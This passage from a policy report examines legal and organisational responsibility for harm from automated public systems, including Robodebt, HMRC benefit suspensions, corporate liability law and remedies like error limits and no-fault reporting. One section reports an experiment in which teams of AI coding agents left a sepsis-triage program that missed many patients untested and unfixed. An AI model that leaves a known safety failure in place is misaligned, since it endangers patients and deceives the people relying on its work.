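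In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies the theory to Robodebt as a thought experiment. On this account, the organisation's state of mind was culpable and went well beyond the mistakes and ignorance that ministers and officials claimed. The department kept correcting only the individual debts that the tribunal rejected. This is good evidence of culpability, because an organisation that had merely misunderstood the law would have changed the system after losing a few times.

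Systems intentionality is harder to apply to HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit. The process HMRC ran in autumn 2025 could have reflected either indifference to eligible families or carelessness, and HMRC changed it within weeks. Systems intentionality is most convincing when an organisation keeps a system after learning what it does. When the harm comes quickly and the organisation stops, negligence is usually the better description.

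### Adding up conduct instead of knowledge

Under section 12.4 of the Australian code, a company may be negligent even if no individual employee was, when a court views its conduct "as a whole" by adding together what any number of its employees did. American courts have refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty intention. The Australian rule avoids that problem because negligence does not require anyone to have known of the risk.

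According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, to establish negligence prosecutors must prove a "great falling short" of reasonable care and a high risk of the prohibited result, serious enough to deserve criminal punishment. The court compares the company with a reasonable company, so a company cannot use its staff's limited abilities as an excuse.

Suppose a benefits office hires a private contractor to match records and manage payments. At first the contractor's staff phone every family flagged as having moved. The intake manager reviews 200 calls and finds that 16 (8%) showed the flag to be wrong. The manager drops the calls, believing the payments team writes to families before it stops anything. The payments team doesn't write, because it believes intake still phones. An analyst knows the address register is months out of date, but assumes the calls catch the errors.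 The contractor then acts on 5,000 flags and stops the allowances of 400 families who never moved.

Section 12.4 does not create an offence, so prosecutors would need a separate one that requires only negligence. Parliament could, for example, have made it a crime to stop an eligible family's benefit through negligence.

| What the court must consider | The contractor | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
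| Did its employees do the prohibited act as part of their work? | The payments team stopped 400 eligible families' allowances | Yes |
| Was any one employee criminally negligent? | Each relied on a check that a colleague seemed to be doing | Probably not, so the court can add up their conduct |
| Did the company as a whole fall far short of reasonable care? | It ended its only contact with families and did not tell the team that relied on it | Probably |
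| Was there a high risk of the prohibited result? | Its own review had found that 8% of flags were wrong | It depends on how the court measures the risk |
| Does the failure deserve criminal punishment? | Hundreds of families lost income, but nobody intended it and the company had tested the change | Uncertain |

The question about risk is the most awkward. Any one flagged family had an 8% chance of being eligible, which few people would call high. But the contractor was almost certain to stop payments to at least one eligible family. Even with only 50 flags, the chance of that would be over 98%. A prosecutor would therefore prefer to describe the offence in terms of the whole operation, while the defence would prefer to consider each family separately.

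The evidence would favour the prosecution. Section 12.4 allows a court to infer negligence from a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons", and the contractor's failure fits that description almost exactly.

The case could have been more complicated if the contractor's program had stopped the payments by itself. *Division 12*, from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that for most offences a company can act only through a human agent, so prosecutors would have had to base the charge on something a person did, such as deciding to switch the program on.

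Section 12.4 applies when nobody was negligent to the criminal standard, but several people at the contractor may still have been a little careless, so a conviction would not prove that everyone there was blameless. The intake manager, for instance, could have asked the payments team whether it really wrote to families. The section therefore suits the case Thompson conceded, in which the individual faults are together much smaller than the harm. It could also apply if every employee had acted reasonably, but a court would seldom need to decide whether they had. There appears to be no published count of how often prosecutors have relied on it.

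### Switzerland's missing culprit

Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code creates two kinds of liability. Under its first paragraph, as translated in Lawbrary's *Art. 102 Liability under the criminal law*, a company is liable if three things are true:

- Someone committed a crime in the company in the course of its normal business.
- It is not possible to attribute the crime to a specific person.
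- The reason is the company's "inadequate organisation".

Suppose someone at a trading company defrauds a customer with a forged invoice, sent from an account that six employees share. If the company kept no record of who used the account, the company itself is liable for the fraud and can be fined up to 5 million francs.

The benefits contractor would escape this rule because nobody there committed a crime. The first paragraph applies when a culprit exists but investigators cannot identify them. It also gives companies a reason to name someone, since this form of liability disappears once prosecutors can attribute the crime to an individual. That encourages good record-keeping, but it could also encourage a company to blame whoever was most closely involved in the failure.

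The second paragraph covers a list of serious offences, including bribery and money laundering. If a company failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent one of these offences, it is liable whether or not an individual is.

The article has been in force since 2003, but *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Hassberger and Connor, 2026) reports that for more than a decade prosecutors rarely used it and pursued individuals almost exclusively. Larger cases have followed. A commodity trader had to pay 94 million francs in 2019 (CMS, *Corporate Liability for Lack of Corruption Prevention*, 2019), and another company had to pay 81 million in 2023 (Mondaq, *Company convicted for insufficient compliance measures against bribery*). These sums far exceed the maximum fine because the authorities can add a compensatory order. Both cases concerned corruption, so they are little guide to how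 Swiss law would treat harm caused by honest mistakes.

### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

After the Zeebrugge trial and other failed prosecutions, the British Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organisation commits this offence if:

- it owed the person who died a duty of care;
- "the way in which its activities are managed or organised" caused the death;
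- this was a gross breach of the duty, meaning that its conduct fell "far below what can reasonably be expected";
- the way senior management ran things was "a substantial element in the breach".

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* says prosecutors in England and Wales can add together the failings of several people. Senior managers' own failings need not be gross, and nobody need have foreseen the death. But an organisation is not guilty if all the failings were at a junior level. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, it is also not guilty if it had reasonable safeguards and someone died anyway.

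This is close to the Australian rule on negligence, but it adds a test for senior management and is much narrower. Because the offence requires a death, it could not apply to the contractor, or to HMRC for leaving families without money.

Prosecutors have used the corporate manslaughter law far less than campaigners expected. Hazards, a magazine on workplace safety, reports a projection of about 45 cases a year, based on past workplace deaths. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 cases between 2011 and 2023, about three a year, and 29 ended in conviction. In Scotland, RoSPA, a safety charity, cites trade union research that found no recorded prosecutions.

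Most of the convicted organisations are small. The first was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, convicted after a pit collapsed on an employee taking soil samples. A parliamentary committee had predicted this bias in 2005. If a factory's top managers cause a death, they are the company's senior management if the company has only that factory, but they might not be if it owns ten.

*Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* (Bennett and Alghrani, 2026) shows how the same problem protects hospitals. No National Health Service trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) has ever been convicted under the Act. The first trust to be prosecuted was charged with manslaughter over the death of Frances Cappuccini after a caesarean section in 2012, but the judge stopped the case against it for lack of evidence. He had ruled that prosecutors did not need to name individual managers but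 had to identify the level of management at fault.

The second case shows which elements of corporate manslaughter are difficult to prove. Alice Figueiredo died in a London mental health unit in 2015 after suffocating herself with a bag from a communal toilet. In the preceding five months she had harmed herself 39 times and had obtained plastic bin liners on the ward 18 times. In 2025 a jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of failing to ensure patients' safety. The lesser offence does not require a gross breach, a failing by senior management, or proof that the failure caused the death.

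Bennett and Alghrani want Parliament to define senior management more clearly, so that in healthcare it includes whoever controls safety-critical systems such as staffing. Roper (2022) thinks the main problem is the complicated way the authorities enforce the law, rather than its wording. The 73% conviction rate gives Roper some support, because it suggests that prosecutors can usually prove the offence when they bring a case. But they may mainly prosecute small companies, where the senior management test is easy to meet.

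### Whether prosecutors can charge a public body

The organisations in most of this report's cases are public, and many countries protect public organisations from such laws. The Dutch state's immunity is an extreme example. In Switzerland, according to the text on droit-bilingue.ch, article 102 covers some public corporations but excludes territorial bodies (*Gebietskörperschaften*), so it does not apply to the federal state, the cantons or the municipalities. In Australia, whether the federal government has special immunities is highly contentious, according to Bant.

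The United Kingdom goes further than most. Prosecutors ordinarily cannot charge a Crown body with a crime, but the 2007 Act makes an exception for police forces and a list of government departments. It also covers councils and NHS trusts. However, exemptions remove much of this liability. They protect decisions on public policy, including how to allocate public money, and many functions that only the state can perform, probably including stopping a state benefit. The Act also partly exempts police work, so if British police wrongly scored a woman's risk as low and her husband then killed her, prosecutors of the force would face serious obstacles even before they had to prove a gross breach.

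Immunity can make an organisation's legal form matter more than its conduct. Under the imaginary offence above, a court could convict the private contractor for dropping the phone calls. If the benefits office had done the same work with its own staff, the court might have had to dismiss the case without considering the evidence.

### Who pays the fine

Velasquez objects that punishing a corporation hurts innocent people, and the criminal law scholar Weigend reports in *Forms of Robot Liability* that this objection is common. The objection is stronger for a public body. Shareholders choose to invest and gain when a company saves money on safety, but the patients and benefit claimants hurt by punishing a public body have no such choice.

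In Britain criminal fines ultimately go to the Treasury, so a fine on a public body largely moves public money from one account to another, and taxpayers as a whole lose little. The loss falls on the people who depend on the fined body. Bennett and Alghrani expect a hospital trust to respond by leaving posts vacant and postponing maintenance, which could make it less safe.

The sentencing guideline for corporate manslaughter sets fines of £180,000 to £20 million. It also advises courts to reduce fines substantially for public bodies if payment would significantly damage their services. Smaller fines protect patients but weaken the deterrent. Bennett and Alghrani propose that courts first order improvements, with protected funding and an independent monitor, and impose a fine only if necessary to protect the public. This seems right for hospitals and benefits offices, whose managers do not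 personally gain from the money a fine would take.

### Whether punishment deters errors or hides them

The usual argument for punishing organisations is deterrence. Weigend argues that criminal liability gives companies a strong incentive to select, train and supervise their staff properly. Like Diamantis, he thinks it could in principle extend to harm caused by a company's AI systems. He concedes that corporate criminal liability owes more to pragmatism than to consistent legal theory.

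The British figures give reason to doubt that the threat of a corporate manslaughter conviction deters much by itself. At three prosecutions a year, a large organisation is very unlikely to face one. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) nevertheless credits the Act with a "transformative effect on how businesses operate". That may be true, but Kingsley Napley is a law firm, and firms like it have an interest in clients taking the Act seriously. Heavier fines for ordinary safety offences, which prosecutors can prove much more easily, could also explain a change in how businesses behave.

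Public condemnation is a better reason for finding fault in the organisation. When no individual is guilty, a verdict against the organisation may be the only official statement that the victims suffered a wrong and not just bad luck. A verdict can convey this even if the fine is small, but compensation doesn't, particularly when the organisation pays without admitting anything.

The main argument against punishment is that people who fear it stop reporting mistakes. British law gives them some reason to stop, because prosecutors can use an earlier near miss as evidence that a breach was gross. A hospital that carefully records its near misses may therefore be creating evidence against itself. Bennett and Alghrani cite research suggesting that a culture of learning does more than fines to make hospitals open. They also quote one of those researchers, Oliver Quick, who warns that the link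 between legal duties and safe care is "relatively poorly understood".

Rules that require a guilty individual can also encourage concealment. Bant argues that they reward companies and governments for scattering information so that no one person knows enough to be blamed. The Australian negligence rule has the opposite effect, because failing to pass on information is itself evidence of negligence.

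The contractor's review of 200 calls illustrates both incentives. The record of that review would have been the company's best defence if the intake manager had sent the results to the payments team and the team had started writing to families, but the prosecution's best evidence if everyone had received the results and ignored them. A company that intends to fix its errors therefore has good reason to record them, while one that expects not to fix them reduces its legal risk by not looking for them.

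## Remedies that do not depend on finding a culprit

A court can punish an organisation only after something has gone wrong, and only if it finds fault somewhere. Other remedies do not require a finding of fault. Chemical plants, airlines and health systems have used several of them for decades, so we know something about how they work and where they fail.

### An owner who can stop the system

The simplest remedy is to name one owner who is accountable for an algorithmic system and can switch it off. The owner's job is to notice problems that no single team is responsible for. In the imaginary benefits office, an owner could have asked intake, payments and the analysts what happened after a flag. HMRC had no such owner when it moved the payroll check.

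Many organisations have arrangements that only appear to make someone responsible for AI risk. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, lists three answers executives commonly give when asked who is responsible: they have a committee, the IT department has approved the tool, or they trust their staff. But committees mostly deliberate and recommend, and an IT department can confirm that a system is secure without knowing whether anyone should act on its output. The column relies on conversations and has no data, but HMRC's rollout fits its description.

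The owner of a risk also needs to hear bad news reliably and, preferably, to have no stake in the savings from accepting that risk. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle program, but nobody told him that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the Challenger launch. At Uber's self-driving division, the head of operations was also the safety manager, so the same person was responsible for the safety of the test cars and for keeping them on the road.

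### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Some of the most direct experimental evidence on naming an owner comes from software. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single AI agents and to teams. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing too many cases and exceeding the budget.

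Teams generally missed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. The manager had split the job into eight modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to try to fix the program when they found that it was missing patients.

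The table compares several arrangements with the basic team, averaged across five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
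| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The lead's effect was uneven on two models, and combining the lead with the specification was more reliable. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

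The single agents and the team members were the same model, so the difference must have come from how the work was organised rather than from worse motives or abilities. This supports the idea that an organisation can fail without having worse people in it. However, a human coder who saw the program miss dying patients and left it alone would be at fault, so this is not quite an example of a failure in which no one did wrong.

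The study does not show how much an owner would help a human organisation. The agents had no careers to protect and had not had years to get used to a problem. Their safety lead could rewrite a colleague's work without asking, which few human owners can do. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only models made by Anthropic, where two of them work. In a second job, building a news recommender, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the failure to check explained them less well. The finding that making everyone responsible for safety did little is the most likely to apply to people, because psychologists have long found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

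### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

An organisation could name an owner mainly to have someone to dismiss. The owner would then be a moral crumple zone, and the managers above would be safer than before. This is most likely when the owner has no real power to stop the system, or can stop it only by missing a savings target someone else set.

A written record of what the owner asked for and who refused it gives the owner some protection. Suppose the owner in the benefits office asks for two more clerks to phone flagged families and the ministry says no. If the owner keeps the program running anyway, the owner and the ministry are both partly responsible. If the owner stops it and the ministry orders it to resume, the ministry bears most of the responsibility. Spain's 2025 rules for VioGén similarly require police who cannot provide the required protection to record this and tell whoever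 controls the staff. A record will not stop newspapers from blaming the owner, but it gives an investigator a reason to examine decisions made above the owner.

### Reassessing risk when someone removes a check

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Workers had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, and nobody had properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it. The accident helped persuade the industry to adopt "management of change". Since 1992, American rules for plants with dangerous chemicals have required written procedures for nearly every change except a like-for-like replacement. The company must first consider how the change affects safety and inform the workers it affects.

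A benefits office could apply the same rule to its checks. Anyone who wanted to drop, move or shorten one would have to establish which errors it catches, how often, what will catch them afterwards, and who relies on it. The intake manager's trial showed how often the check caught errors, but the manager would have had to ask the payments team to find out who relied on it. The assessment should also cover checks the organisation has already removed. Uber had a reason for each change to its test cars but never considered their combined effect.

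This remedy suits decay that begins with a decision. It is much weaker against practical drift. The helicopter crews over Iraq never asked anyone to approve their different radio codes, and no one at HMRC decided to lengthen its search period. To catch such changes, an organisation has to check periodically whether its staff and software still follow the written procedure. Even in the chemical industry, it is hard to say how many accidents management of change has prevented, because companies adopted it alongside many other safety rules.

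### Error limits that halt a rollout

An organisation can decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate and stop automatically if errors exceed that limit. In many clinical trials, an independent committee similarly checks the results at fixed points and can recommend ending the trial.

Suppose the benefits office accepts that 5% of the allowances it stops will belong to eligible families. It works in batches of 200, so it expects ten errors in each. If it halted a batch at 11 errors, it would halt about 42% of batches by chance alone. If it halted at 17, it would halt only about one batch in 40 by chance. The higher limit would still halt about four batches in five if the true error rate were 10%, and nearly every batch if it were 15%.

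The office learns of most errors only when families reply, so it should hold back larger batches until it has results from earlier ones. HMRC increased its new enquiries fivefold when few claimants had reached their deadline. The office can count confirmed errors against the whole batch, and it shouldn't rely on the error rate among closed cases, which, as at HMRC, may look too high at first. Once the count of confirmed errors reaches 17, the office can stop without waiting for more replies, because they cannot lower it.

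A limit does little good if the organisation sets it too high. A limit based on HMRC's pilot, for example, would have allowed about two wrongful suspensions in every five. (The weekly cap in HMRC's 2026 restart limits how much harm an error can do, but a cap alone does not stop the exercise.)

When a limit halts a rollout, someone who is not responsible for the rollout should decide whether it resumes. In the space shuttle program, Lawrence Mulloy imposed a launch constraint and then repeatedly waived it himself.

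### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports.

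The FAA will not fine people who report their own violation, or suspend their licences, if they meet these conditions:

- They sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA may still record a violation it discovers in another way. The protection is therefore narrower than "no-fault" suggests, and an equivalent scheme in Australia would not have covered Mark Withnell's deception over Robodebt.

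People have submitted more than two million reports, but the number does not measure how common any problem is, because reporting is voluntary and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in preventing crashes. A benefits clerk has less to gain from reporting, and would need a promise of immunity from everyone who could impose a penalty, since a manager's promise does not bind a prosecutor.

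Confidential reporting is a good remedy for structural secrecy because a warning can bypass the managers who would otherwise summarise it, but it does not make anyone act on the warning. NASA created a confidential system for reporting its own safety concerns in 1987, after the Challenger accident, and the system did not prevent the loss of Columbia.

### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Uber crash, has been fully independent of the US Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise regulators as well as companies. It looks for causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order a change. When it makes recommendations to the department, the transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies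 less reason to resist them.

This separation partly answers Thompson's objection that an inquiry that avoids blame may produce weaker recommendations. The NTSB can describe what individuals did, and prosecutors can investigate the same people separately. But even though the NTSB does not assign legal blame, the public can still blame an operator when the NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause, as it did in the Uber case.

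The NTSB also invites the companies involved to help with its investigations, because they understand the equipment. This speeds up the work but gives them a chance to influence it. For welfare, the bigger difficulty is knowing when to investigate. A plane crash is obvious, but each family that loses an allowance may think it is the only one. An equivalent body for automated decisions would need the power to open an investigation in response to a pattern of complaints or tribunal rulings. Such a body could have asked why Human Services kept correcting individual Robodebt debts without changing the method that produced them.

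### Britain's proposed duty of candour

Investigators depend on what public bodies disclose. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would oblige British public bodies and officials to help certain investigations, even when doing so harms their own interests. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a two-stage duty. Bodies and officials must first tell an inquiry if they have relevant information. When the inquiry directs them to, they must then provide the information, point out what is especially significant and correct any errors. The head of the body must take all reasonable steps to ensure it complies. Failing in the duty is an offence if the person intends to impede the inquiry or, at the second stage, is reckless about impeding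 it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The duty can also apply to contractors, such as a company whose faulty software seriously affected the public.

A public body must usually also give the inquiry a position statement with its own account of events. This could be the most useful part when nobody has lied, because it forces the body to put together what its teams separately know. The offence punishes obstructing the inquiry, not the original mistake, so it is compatible with no-fault reporting. Still, staff may hesitate to report an error if they expect an inquiry to demand the report later.

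The duty would cover inquiries set up by ministers and coroners' investigations, among others, but would not automatically cover an ombudsman's investigation like the one Serena Wilson misled in Australia. The Public Law Project urged Parliament to close this gap in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to extend the duty to ombudsman investigations.

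The bill is not yet law. It passed the House of Commons on 14 July 2026, ten months after the government introduced it, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to introduce a ‘Hillsborough Law’?* (2026). UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) shows that it was still in the House of Lords on 26 November. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, lists a December 2026 briefing for the Lords' report stage, one of the last stages before a final vote there.

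### Compensation without proof of fault

Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without asking who was at fault, and in return they cannot sue for ordinary damages. For many years, patients hurt by medical treatment were a partial exception, because they had to show either a medical error or a rare and severe complication. A 2005 reform removed the need to show error, so patients could claim without accusing a doctor.

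HMRC could have done something similar for the families whose Child Benefit it wrongly suspended. If it had automatically added £100 to each refund, the roughly 14,400 families would have received about £1.44 million. That is 450 times the compensation it had paid by April 2026, but only 2.4% of what the first rollout saved. Automatic payments would also have given wrongful suspensions a monetary cost, which HMRC did not include when it calculated the return on its pilot.

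Victims may still have to prove that they were harmed. Dutch parents did not need to identify a guilty official, but the recovery agency's first test still wrongly rejected thousands of them. Automatic payment works best when an agency's own records show who lost money. It does little to fix the process that caused the harm, and if the payments are small, the agency might treat them as a running cost.

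### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use AI

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these remedies compulsory for "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to decide who receives benefits and some that police use.

- *Human oversight.* Deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design the system so that those people can override or stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For certain facial recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police.
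- *Monitoring.* Deployers must watch how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it seriously threatens people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities.
- *Impact assessment.* Before first use, public bodies and some private ones must describe whom the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must update the assessment when these facts change.

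The duty to update comes close to requiring a new risk assessment whenever a check is removed. But the Act sets no error limit that would halt a rollout, and it lets a deployer divide oversight among several people without making any one person responsible for it. The two-person rule also has the same weakness as the Fargo detective's comparison, since two people looking at the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake.

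These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before that date. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Systems in use before the new dates, such as VioGén, have separate transitional rules.

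The Act would also miss some of the failures most like the one at the benefits office, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's data matching would therefore probably fall outside it, even if they had been used in an EU country.

### When safeguards become ritual

All of these remedies create procedures, and people can follow a procedure without thinking about its purpose. NASA already had many signed records for the booster seals, so another form would probably not have prevented the Challenger disaster.

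Stanford Law School suggests testing whether human review of an AI system is more than a formality by imagining that an organisation used the system a hundred times as much. Who would review the additional decisions, and who could investigate a failure? If the organisation expects the same few people to approve everything, their approval will mean very little.

An organisation can also test whether a check works. Some airport scanners occasionally add a fake image of a weapon to a bag on the screen, to test whether the screener notices. The benefits office could plant flags on invented families whose files show that they still live in the country. If reviewers approve 45 out of 50 of these flags, the check catches about one such error in ten, however complete the paperwork is. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones closely enough that reviewers could not tell them apart.

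If a check fails this test, the office should repair or drop it, because a useless check takes time that reviewers could spend on a better one. Dropping it would require the same risk assessment as removing any other check, but the office would already know how little protection it provided.
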